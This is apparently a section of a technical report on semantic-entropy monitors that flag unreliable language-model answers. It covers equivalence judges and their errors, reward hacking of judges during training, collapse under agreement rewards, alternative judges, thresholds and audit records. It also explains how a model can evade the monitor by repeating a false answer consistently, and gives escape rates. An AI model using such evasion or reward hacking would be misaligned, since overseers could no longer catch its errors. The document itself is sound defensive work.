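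The most direct evidence about entailment models as judges is in an appendix to the same paper. In early experiments on free-form questions, Zhang and colleagues used DeBERTa to cluster the answers. The clusters were poor, and training "suffered from frequent reward hacking" until they replaced DeBERTa with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to check answers. They give no figures and no examples of the hacked answers. False merges were probably responsible, since those are the errors that raise this reward, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

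### Which of the judge's errors training finds

A model doesn't learn to exploit every error its judge makes during training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward programs and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, a Qwen model trained with rewards flipped for a random 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards, though a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another, a checker wrongly accepted any response with one particular feature, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar checker made its mistake only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

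On this account, an error is exploitable when the model already produces the relevant feature sometimes and the judge reliably rewards it. The damage roughly followed the product of how often the model produced the feature and how reliably the judge rewarded it. For an equivalence judge, this suggests that confusing nearby dates is more dangerous than confusing swapped roles, even if the judge makes both errors equally often. A model that is unsure of a date already produces nearby years, but for most questions it would rarely swap who did what to whom. No experiment has tested this prediction on clusters.

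Accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well a judge resists exploitation. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using several programs that compare its answer with a known correct one. They fine-tuned a small language model to make these comparisons better, and on difficult cases its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But the fine-tuned checker was easier to exploit, and the model trained with it reached only 55.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the model trained with the same checker before fine-tuning.

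Huang and colleagues also found that checkers that write out their reasoning were easy to fool with meaningless text, while those that return a verdict directly resisted it well and led to no hacking in a training run. This seems to conflict with the EMPO results, where DeBERTa failed even though it returns a label directly. EMPO's replacement for DeBERTa normally writes out its reasoning, which Huang and colleagues found to be a weakness, but EMPO reads its yes-or-no verdict without letting it reason first.

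One possible explanation is that the judge in Huang and colleagues' experiments compares the model's answer with a fixed reference answer, so the model controls only half of the judge's input. In EMPO the model controls both halves, and a change in style that affects every answer alters both. This is a guess, because the judges also differ in size and training. Still, these differences mean that results about answer-checkers shouldn't reassure anyone who trains on agreement between samples.

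### Collapse without any error by the judge

Rewarding agreement can ruin a model even when the judge is always right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small Qwen model with a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the majority and 0 for the rest. Accuracy at first kept pace with training on correct answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. They also varied the main settings of five methods that reward a model for confidence or agreement, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps.

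According to their theory, this happens because the probability of the majority answer rises towards 1, whether it is right or wrong, as long as the majority answer stays the same. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for low entropy, the answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training strengthened the initial preference.

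*JURY-RL* (2026) points out that the penalty on minority answers also increases as agreement grows. When nine answers agree and one differs, each majority answer gets an advantage of +0.33 and the minority answer gets −3.0. When 99 agree and one differs, the advantages are +0.10 and −9.95. A rare correct answer is therefore penalised most when it is the only remaining sign of uncertainty.

In extreme cases the model gives one answer to every problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for an odd fact that He and colleagues had observed, which is that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but regularly failed with 512 or more. With N problems, each one contributes only 1/N of the training signal to what the model learns about that problem alone. A general tendency, such as a preference for a certain number, collects the signal from all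 of them. In Ding's simplified model, the tendency wins once the number of problems exceeds roughly

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\, G}$$

λ is how strongly the shared tendency moves each answer, δ is the size of the initial random bias in that tendency, and G is larger when the model begins less confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. Simulations of the simplified model agreed with the formula. In a small neural network, removing the shared tendency prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. However, the theory was no better at predicting individual runs than a rule that always predicts collapse.

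A habit of wording answers so that the judge treats different ones as equivalent would be a shared tendency of this kind, since it would help the model on every question. If Ding's account applies here, training on many questions would favour such a habit over learning a separate fixed answer to each. This is an inference, because Ding's experiments had no fallible judge.

EMPO's published curves show accuracy rising throughout, and He and colleagues didn't train any models with it. Its filters may have prevented a fall in accuracy, or training may have stopped before one began. The choice of model probably matters too. EMPO failed to converge on Llama 3 base models, and Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models, which were pretrained on much more mathematics, benefited from self-generated rewards but Llama models didn't.

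### Why a model rarely needs to fool the judge

A model can get a false answer past the monitor just by repeating it, since consistent answers get an uncertainty score of zero even with a perfect judge. This is a serious objection to worrying about exploitation of the judge, at least by a model that evades its monitor on purpose.

Repetition is also easy for the model, which doesn't need to know which judge the monitor uses, or that there is a monitor. A monitor with ten samples and an alarm threshold of 0.4 tolerates one stray answer but not two. A model that gives the same false answer in 95% of samples escapes the alarm 91% of the time. At 90% consistency it escapes 74% of the time, and at 80% it escapes 38% of the time.

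Models already give wrong answers with high certainty without any intention to deceive. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that between 10% and 40% of hallucinations exceeded its threshold for high certainty. *HACK* (2025) measured certainty with semantic entropy and found that Mistral models produced more high-certainty hallucinations at a sampling temperature of 0.5 than at 1. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy only compares a model's possible answers with each other, so it can't show whether any of them is correct.

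Kuhn and colleagues say that their method doesn't protect against deception. They suggest combining a model's internal states with its outputs to stay ahead of more capable models. Combining them may well be a better direction than improving the judge.

### When the judge's flaws would still matter

The objection holds only if the model has one false answer to repeat. A model that is making something up will vary its answers, and the judge can hide this variation by merging answers that look alike. Six sentences that recommend a dose in the same words but with different numbers share nearly all their text, and the shortcuts described earlier could lead a judge to treat them as equivalent. This can happen without the model trying to exploit the judge.

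Training can make this form more common even if the reward never includes the judge. Many developers train models to answer in a fixed style, which increases the overlap between answers that differ in substance. The effect is untested, but an auditor can look for it by comparing the judge's false-merge rate before and after a change in style.

The differences a judge misses also matter more when it is hard for the model to give the same false answer every time. The model can easily repeat a single name in answer to a trivia question, but for a long medical history or a list of references it would have to repeat dozens of invented details, and a good judge would count any change as disagreement. If the judge overlooks small differences in long texts, the model doesn't have to repeat every detail exactly.

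In audits that treat agreement as the warning sign, such as *VISTA*, the risk is instead that the judge separates responses with the same meaning. A model with a uniform slant on a topic could then escape notice if it worded the slant differently each time. Here too, training for varied style could produce this behavior without anyone intending it.

### Checks for training pressure

An auditor should start by finding out whether the judge's verdicts have ever influenced the model, most obviously as a reward. Developers may also have used the verdicts to choose which answers became training examples, which questions the model learned to refuse, or which version of the model to release. These uses apply less pressure than a reward, but all of them favour models that do well under this judge.

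Some uses carry even less risk. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses semantic entropy to order training questions from easy to hard, but bases the reward on the correct answer. A clustering error then misplaces a question in the sequence but doesn't reward a wrong answer.

A second judge is useful only if no part of training or model selection uses it. Huang and colleagues compared the reward in each run with verdicts from GPT-4o, which had agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples. A widening gap between the two revealed the hacking. Roit and colleagues used a separate automatic measure of factual support based on questions and answers. It rose by 14 points during training while the NLI score rose by 31, which confirmed an improvement but suggested a smaller one.

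Adding more judges does not replace human labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

The judge needs a new labelled check after each round of the monitored model's training, because the old labels describe answers the model gave before that round. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. These were different models, not stages of one training run, so the figures only suggest how far a judge's performance could shift.

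The sample size depends on how large a change the auditor needs to detect. If 1% of merged pairs were wrong before training and 5% are wrong afterwards, about 280 independent pairs from each round give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 pairs per round.

The false-merge rate is the one to track, rather than the share of merges that are wrong, because training can move the two in opposite directions. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, by the same rough estimate as before, the share of unsupported summaries that the judge accepted rose from 50% to 88%, while the share of accepted summaries that were unsupported fell from 57% to 40%.

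**A falling score without rising accuracy.** The auditor needs a set of questions with known answers that the model hasn't trained on, and should record the uncertainty score and the accuracy after each round. A falling score proves nothing by itself. As Cao and colleagues note, ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers also makes a model's outputs less varied. The held-out judge helps to separate the explanations:

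| Monitor's score | Accuracy | Held-out judge | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Finds more agreement | Ordinary learning |
| Falls | Flat or falling | Finds more agreement | The model repeats wrong answers more consistently, or its answers have become vaguer |
| Falls | Flat or falling | Finds as much disagreement as before | The answers have moved into the first judge's blind spots |
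| Falls | Rises | Finds as much disagreement as before | Some real learning, with new false merges as well |

Answer length helps identify vagueness, as it did with the small summariser. Rising accuracy doesn't show that the judge is reliable, because the remaining wrong answers may be the ones it can't separate from correct ones. The auditor should also recompute the AUROC on answers from the latest round only.

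Semantic entropy is calculated separately for each question, so it can't show that a model has begun to give the same answer to unrelated questions. As a further check, a short script can count, without a judge, how often the most common answer appears across the whole set. However, a varied mix of answers doesn't rule out collapse. When Ding added a reward for variety across problems, the small network stopped favouring a single answer, but a different shared pattern took over and accuracy still suffered.

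## Changing the judge: alternatives, recalibration and records

An operator whose judge fails an audit can replace it, switch to a score that doesn't need yes-or-no verdicts, or draw some of the answers from a second model. Each change fixes some errors and brings new ones:

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | Follows instructions about precision or refusals | Many calls per question | Mistakes it shares with a related monitored model |
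| Embedding distance | One pass per answer | A cutoff that needs tuning | Merges of answers that differ only in a number or name |
| Graded scores | Borderline verdicts matter less | Comparison of every pair | Small errors on many pairs add up |
| Exact matching on a declared field | No judge model, fully repeatable | Someone has to define the field | Paraphrases count as different |
| Samples from a second model | Can expose an error the first model always repeats | A second model to run | More disagreement about right answers |

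Exact matching is the safest option where the task allows it. For free text, the best judge is probably a prompted language model that is unrelated to the monitored one. Even a perfect judge can't detect an error that the monitored model repeats in every sample, but sampling from a second model can reveal it.

### Prompted language models

Farquhar and colleagues give the model the question and two answers, labelled "Possible Answer 1" and "Possible Answer 2". They ask whether the first semantically entails the second, and the model must respond with entailment, contradiction or neutral. They chose GPT-3.5 because its verdicts agreed well with human raters and led to good detection of confabulations. Only the agreement is direct evidence of a good judge, since detection results also depend on how the benchmark grades answers.

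An operator can add rules to such a prompt, for instance that a year matches a full date or that all refusals count as one answer. The original prompt has no such rules, so the required precision depends on the model. The monitor also needs a rule for replies that contain none of the three labels. If it treats them as "neutral", unreadable replies cause false splits.

Judging the samples can cost more than generating them. *Anchor and Check* puts the average price across eight open models at $0.070 per 1,000 questions for one short answer and $0.708 for ten. If a verdict costs about as much as an answer, judging ten answers adds $1.26 per 1,000 questions when they all match (18 calls per question) and $6.30 when none do (90 calls).

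The provider of a hosted judge can also retire it. McCabe and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had retired the older model. The 0.790 AUROC in the Nature paper came from a judge that anyone citing the figure now probably can't run.

People often worry that language models used as graders favour text like their own. This matters less for an equivalence judge, which doesn't pick a winner and usually compares two answers from the same model. A preference for whichever answer comes first is also less harmful, because the two-way test is run in both orders, but it can still cause false splits.

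The weaknesses described earlier, reported in 2025 and 2026, are more relevant. Small judges can label conflicting claims neutral, meaningless text can fool checkers, and panels of judges may add little independent information.

The main risk with a related judge is that it shares the monitored model's mistakes. Suppose the monitored model uses "kiwano" and "kiwi" interchangeably, as two names for one fruit. A judge built from the same model would probably rule the two answers equivalent for the same reason, while a judge with different training might distinguish them. *Anchor and Check* found that models repeat their own wrong answers more often than a model from another family does, even under a different prompt. The experiment measured answers rather than verdicts of equivalence, so applying the result to judges is an inference, but it's still a good reason to choose a judge from another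 family.

### Embedding distance

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related content get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, with 1 meaning the same direction. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, skip clustering and use the average similarity over all pairs of the M sampled answers:

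$$\mathrm{SEU}(x) = 1 - \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here eᵢ is the vector for answer i. Their motivation is that entailment separates answers that differ only trivially. DeBERTa failed to match "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" with "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body", although their similarity was 0.974. It also separated two descriptions of heating ice (similarity 0.893) and two of what mammals have in common (0.927).

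But answers can be similar without being equivalent. "The treaty dates from 1848" and "The treaty dates from 1849" contradict each other, yet they have the same subject and nearly the same words, so their vectors should be very close. Suppose their similarity is 0.97. If ten answers split evenly between the two years, 25 of the 45 pairs differ, and the uncertainty score is 25/45 × 0.03, or about 0.017. Ten paraphrases of a single answer with an average similarity of 0.93 would score 0.07, about four times as high. No threshold could flag the disagreement about the year without also flagging the paraphrases.

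Grewal and colleagues' own results suggest this kind of trade-off. They compared the two methods on NQ-Open, each at the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Right answers accepted: embeddings | Right answers accepted: semantic entropy | Wrong answers accepted: embeddings | Wrong answers accepted: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7% | 65.4% | 26.1% | 16.6% |
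| Phi 3.5 | 75.7% | 66.7% | 22.0% | 17.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.5% | 55.7% | 32.9% | 22.6% |

Grewal and colleagues argue that the gain in accepted right answers outweighs the increase in accepted wrong ones. For a monitor, each accepted wrong answer is a missed alarm, and these rose by between 26% and 58%. Different cutoffs could change this balance, so the table doesn't prove that embeddings always miss more wrong answers.

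The average-similarity method did less well in later tests. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, compared ten uncertainty scores on four models and four question sets. Average similarity had the lowest mean AUROC for every model, 5.6 to 6.8 points below semantic entropy. Li and Du sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1, whereas Grewal and colleagues sampled five at 0.5, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results. Li and Du say that embeddings mainly capture topic and can be similar for related answers that are factually inconsistent.

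**Clustering the vectors.** *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) groups answers whose average cosine similarity is at least 0.95. It then multiplies each cluster's share of the answers by the average similarity within that cluster and computes the entropy of the results. Only the mitochondria pair above would merge at that cutoff, although *SINdex* uses a different embedding model, so its similarities would differ somewhat.

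*SINdex* ran 60 times faster than entailment clustering with 200 answers per question. The speedup is smaller with ten answers, where ten embedding passes replace between 18 and 90 calls to the judge. AUROC was up to 9.3 points higher than for semantic entropy, but the grading may have inflated this difference. An answer counted as correct only if its similarity to the reference answer exceeded 0.95, using the same embedding model and cutoff as the clustering. A right answer in unusual words could count as wrong, and the same variation in wording would raise the uncertainty score.

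The *SINdex* formula is also undefined for a cluster with one answer, because it averages similarity over pairs within each cluster. If the code sets that average to 1, ten unrelated answers score 2.303, but if the code sets it to 0, they score zero, the same as perfect agreement. An operator who adopts the method has to check which value the code uses.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (November 2026) chooses the number of clusters automatically. It tries different numbers, rejects any grouping with a cluster that is too loose, and prefers groupings whose clusters are compact and far apart. It had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On SVAMP, where the answers are numbers, it was best for only one of four models. This fits the expected weakness, but the differences were too small to prove it.

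The method starts its search at two clusters and returns one cluster only if all the vectors are practically identical. It would therefore always split nine answers of "Paris" and one of "It's Paris" into two clusters, even though they mean the same thing. The method also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't suit a monitor that receives only text.

Tuning its settings also takes labelled data. The experimenters chose them separately for each model and dataset to maximise AUROC, which requires knowing which answers are right. The average limit on looseness was 0.11 for Falcon and 0.23 for Llama 2 Chat, roughly equivalent to cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.97, so a cutoff that works for one monitored model may be wrong for another. In the comparison with human labels described earlier, McCabe and colleagues likewise found that agreement depended on the radius.

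### Scores without yes-or-no verdicts

Graded scores keep the entailment model but do not force each pair of answers into "same" or "different". For example, a spectral measure by Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) weights each pair by the average of its entailment probabilities in the two directions, then uses these weights to estimate how many distinct meanings the answers contain.

Take three answers to a question about a launch date: "1 October 1998", "1998" and "2001". Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.95 that the full date entails the year and 0.05 for the reverse, so their weight is 0.5. It gives zero for every pair that includes 2001. With each answer fully matching itself, the weights are

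$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The method divides each weight by the square root of the product of its row total and its column total. The row totals here are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, which gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.67 & 0.33 & 0 \\ 0.33 & 0.67 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix, which measure how strongly the answers form separate groups, are 1, 1 and 0.33. The positive ones add up to 2.33 meanings. The two-way test would have given three clusters, and a judge that ignored precision would have given two.

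Small errors can add up in this score. If ten answers are all different, the score should be 10, but it falls to 5.3 if the judge gives every pair an entailment probability of 0.1. The two-way test would ignore those low probabilities and treat all ten answers as different.

Kernel language entropy (Nikitin and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes neutral pairs from contradictory ones. As McCabe and colleagues describe it, each direction adds 1 to a pair's weight for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The weights form a graph, and a mathematical smoothing step, the heat kernel, spreads each answer's influence to those connected with it. The score is the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1. With the usual smoothing setting of 0.3, ten answers would score as follows:

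| Relation between every pair of answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 0 | 0.15 |
| One entails the other, and the reverse is neutral | 2.303 | 0.50 |
| Neutral in both directions | 2.303 | 1.30 |
| Contradiction in both directions | 2.303 | 2.303 |

This is an advantage for long answers, which often differ in detail without conflicting. But the score of a unanimous set isn't zero, and it depends on the number of samples. Three answers that all entail each other score 0.73. The method also can't correct a confident mistake by the judge. If the judge classifies "1848" and "1849" as entailing each other, an even split between them scores 0.15, the same as unanimous agreement.

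The evidence on detection is mixed. McCabe and colleagues found that the spectral measure and kernel language entropy ranked among the best of eleven methods, above semantic entropy. In Li and Du's tests, kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy on three of four models, but the spectral measure was 0.8 to 2.6 points worse than semantic entropy on all four. The studies used different models and datasets, and probably different similarity weights.

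Li and Du's own method combines embeddings with entailment, lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and computes a type of entropy that gives rare meanings less influence. Its mean AUROC was 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than semantic entropy's. A much simpler graded score, based on how strongly each answer connects to the others, came within 0.7 points of their method's mean for every model, so most of the improvement seems to come from graded comparison rather than the method's more elaborate mathematics.

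In their ablation, the smallest model's mean AUROC was 80.9% with equal weight on embeddings and entailment, 80.4% with almost all the weight on entailment, and 79.4% with almost all of it on embeddings. The published algorithm assigns answers to groups using eigenvectors, whose signs are arbitrary, but gives no rule for choosing them. Two software libraries could therefore return different scores for the same answers.

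### Exact matching on a declared field

Many systems only need one part of the answer, such as an amount, a category or an option letter. The operator can require the model to put it in a declared field and compare only that. *Anchor and Check* uses a separate rule for each type of field:

- For numbers, it removes units and thousands separators and allows a relative difference of one in a million.
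- For categories, it ignores capitals and spaces at the ends.
- For short text, it ignores capitals, punctuation and articles.
- For structured data, it sorts the fields into a standard order before comparing them.

These comparisons take microseconds, cost nothing and always give the same result for the same input. An operator can also read the rule and see why two answers matched, which isn't possible with a neural judge.

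The rules can still be wrong. If the code removes units, it treats "15 mg" and "15 g" as the same dose, and no change in wording will reveal the error. A medical monitor should convert doses to one unit or make the unit a separate field. For short text, "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" count as different answers unless someone lists them as equivalent. The structured-data rule had passed only software tests, because none of the experiments used it.

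Exact matching also ignores everything outside the field, so two answers can agree on "approve" for incompatible reasons. If the reasons matter, they need a separate field or judge. Some responses won't contain a readable field, although this was rare in the experiments, where 0.18% of the main answers remained unreadable after one request to repair the format.

### Samples from a second model

When a model keeps repeating a wrong answer, another model may give a different one. *Anchor and Check* measured how often this happens, using 6,000 questions and eight open models from four families. It compared each model's main answer, given at temperature 0, with a new sample from the same model at temperature 0.8, an answer from the same model to a different prompt, and an answer from a similarly sized model in another family.

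| Question set | Resampling repeats the error | Different prompt repeats the error | Other model repeats the error | Other model agrees when the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 46% | 43% | 32% | 97% |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 43% | 39% | 30% | 97% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 72% | 54% | 44% | 90% |
| ARC (multiple choice) | 77% | 49% | 41% | 97% |
| TriviaQA | 46% | 37% | 22% | 83% |
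| NQ-Open | 41% | 27% | 19% | 67% |

A resampled answer repeated the original error 41% to 77% of the time, and the other model's answer did so 19% to 44% of the time. Some of the matches on multiple-choice questions are due to chance, because there are few wrong options to choose from. The last column shows how often the other model disagreed with right answers. On NQ-Open, it disagreed with a third of them, partly because exact matching counted paraphrases as disagreement.

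Mixing samples from two models also improved semantic entropy. The comparison that matters most for a monitor is how well each method detects errors in one fixed answer, the one the user sees:

| Samples | AUROC, one model | AUROC, two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.802 | 0.837 |
| 10 | 0.824 | 0.851 |

Five samples from two models did better than ten from one, but three samples from the two models did not. Three beat ten when the experiment graded each method on the answer that won its own vote (0.849 against 0.829), but that is a different task. Greedy answers, which the model gives at temperature 0, did better still. Checking the main answer against one from a different prompt and one from the other model gave an AUROC of 0.852 with three calls in total.

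The second model has to be reasonably strong. With one check per answer, AUROC averaged 0.799 when the second model was weaker than the monitored model and 0.843 when it was stronger. Some wrong answers also pass every check. When the system acted only if all three answers agreed, it handled 70.1% of questions automatically, with an error rate of 5.4%, and still acted on 16% of all wrong answers.

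These results come from comparing answers by exact match. In the earlier judge swap, mixing models had a small advantage with ten samples on short text, but it disappeared when an entailment model compared the answers. An operator who adds a second model should therefore label pairs that contain one answer from each model.

### Why a new judge needs a new threshold

A better judge can make a monitor miss more errors if the threshold stays the same. Imagine 1,000 stored questions, 300 of which the model answered wrongly. The old judge often splits equivalent answers. The new one makes fewer false splits, so its scores are lower:

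| Score | Old judge: right answers | Old judge: wrong answers | New judge: right answers | New judge: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 60 | 560 | 80 |
| 0.325 | 160 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.500 or more | 120 | 200 | 90 | 170 |

If we treat all scores of 0.500 or more as equal, AUROC rises from 0.765 to 0.776. But with the threshold at 0.4, the monitor now catches 170 wrong answers instead of 200. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises that to 220 and produces 140 false alarms, compared with 120 under the old judge.

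To set the threshold, the operator needs stored answers labelled correct or incorrect. It's best to choose the threshold on one half of the questions and check it on the other, separately for each main type of question. With 300 wrong answers in the half used for checking, the share caught has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Without these labels, the operator can only choose a threshold that flags the same number of questions as before. That keeps the reviewers' workload steady but doesn't show how many errors the monitor misses.

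Changing the number of samples has a similar effect even with the same judge. In *Anchor and Check*, a rule that acted only when all samples agreed let through 72.5% of questions with five samples, and 7.9% of those had errors. With ten samples, it let through 67.6%, and the error rate fell to 6.3%.

### What to record

Nobody can reconstruct an old alarm from its score alone. For each question, the monitor should store:

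- **The judge:** its exact name and version, where it ran, and the version of the software.
- **The input template:** the full text around the answers, including whether it contains the question.
- **The label rule:** whether entailment means the most probable label or a probability above a cutoff, and how the rule combines the two directions.
- **Truncation:** the length limits for the answers and for the judge's input, and whether either cut anything.
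- **The comparison order:** the order of the answers and which pairs the judge compared.
- **The raw verdicts:** the probabilities or full reply for each direction, before any rule turns them into clusters.
- **The answers:** every sample, with its model, prompt, temperature and time.
- **The result:** the clusters, score, threshold and action taken.

Keeping raw verdicts matters most when the judge is a hosted model, because the provider may change or retire it. An auditor who has the raw verdicts can apply a new label rule to old questions without calling the judge again. *Anchor and Check* recommends numbering each version of the matching rule and sending any decision that changes under a new rule to a review queue, without overwriting the old record.

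These details are easily lost in published work. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 ways of detecting hallucinations on 17 datasets. An appendix discloses that its version of semantic entropy uses RoBERTa-large-MNLI because DeBERTa-large-MNLI didn't work with the software, but a reader of the main results would have no reason to suspect the substitution. Li, Fang and colleagues say that the change affects only the entailment model behind the clusters, which is the judge. In the creativity study described earlier, the same RoBERTa model was the least accurate of the six judges.

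Li and colleagues also disclose that their code weights answers by probability, but weights them equally if any probability is missing or invalid. One run can therefore mix two versions of the score, so a monitor with this fallback should record which version it used for each question.

McCabe and colleagues limited each generated answer to 100 tokens, according to an appendix to their paper. That is ample for the single sentences they requested. But a model that reasons before it answers could reach the limit before stating a conclusion, and the judge would then compare unfinished text.

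*SINdex* describes its clustering method in two different ways. In the main text, the method merges the closest groups first, so the result hardly depends on the order of the answers. In the appendix pseudocode, it takes the answers in order and puts each one in the first cluster that is close enough. The only way to know which method a monitor uses is to check the code it runs.

### When to audit again

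Human labels describe the answers, so they remain valid when the judge changes. The auditor can run a new judge on the old labelled pairs and recompute both error rates. If the pairs were sampled according to the old judge's verdicts, the auditor needs to weight each verdict group by how common that verdict was before sampling. The auditor needs new labels when the answers change.

| Change | Rerun the judge on labelled pairs | Label new pairs | Reset the threshold |
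|---|---|---|---|
| New judge or new version | Yes | If the old sample is too small | Yes |
| New template, label rule or input limit | Yes | If the old sample is too small | Yes |
| Monitored model retrained or replaced | No | Yes | Yes |
| New answer prompt, temperature or answer length limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| New type of question | No | Yes | Yes, for that type |
| Different number of samples | No | No | Yes |
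| Software update | Yes | Only if verdicts change | Only if scores change |

A provider can also change a hosted judge without notice. To detect this, the operator can send the judge the same test pairs every day and compare the verdicts with earlier ones. If an update changes 2% of verdicts at random, a set of 50 pairs has a 64% chance of including at least one change, and a set of 200 has a 98% chance. Some verdicts may vary from day to day without an update, so the operator should measure that normal variation first and investigate when the number of changes clearly exceeds it.
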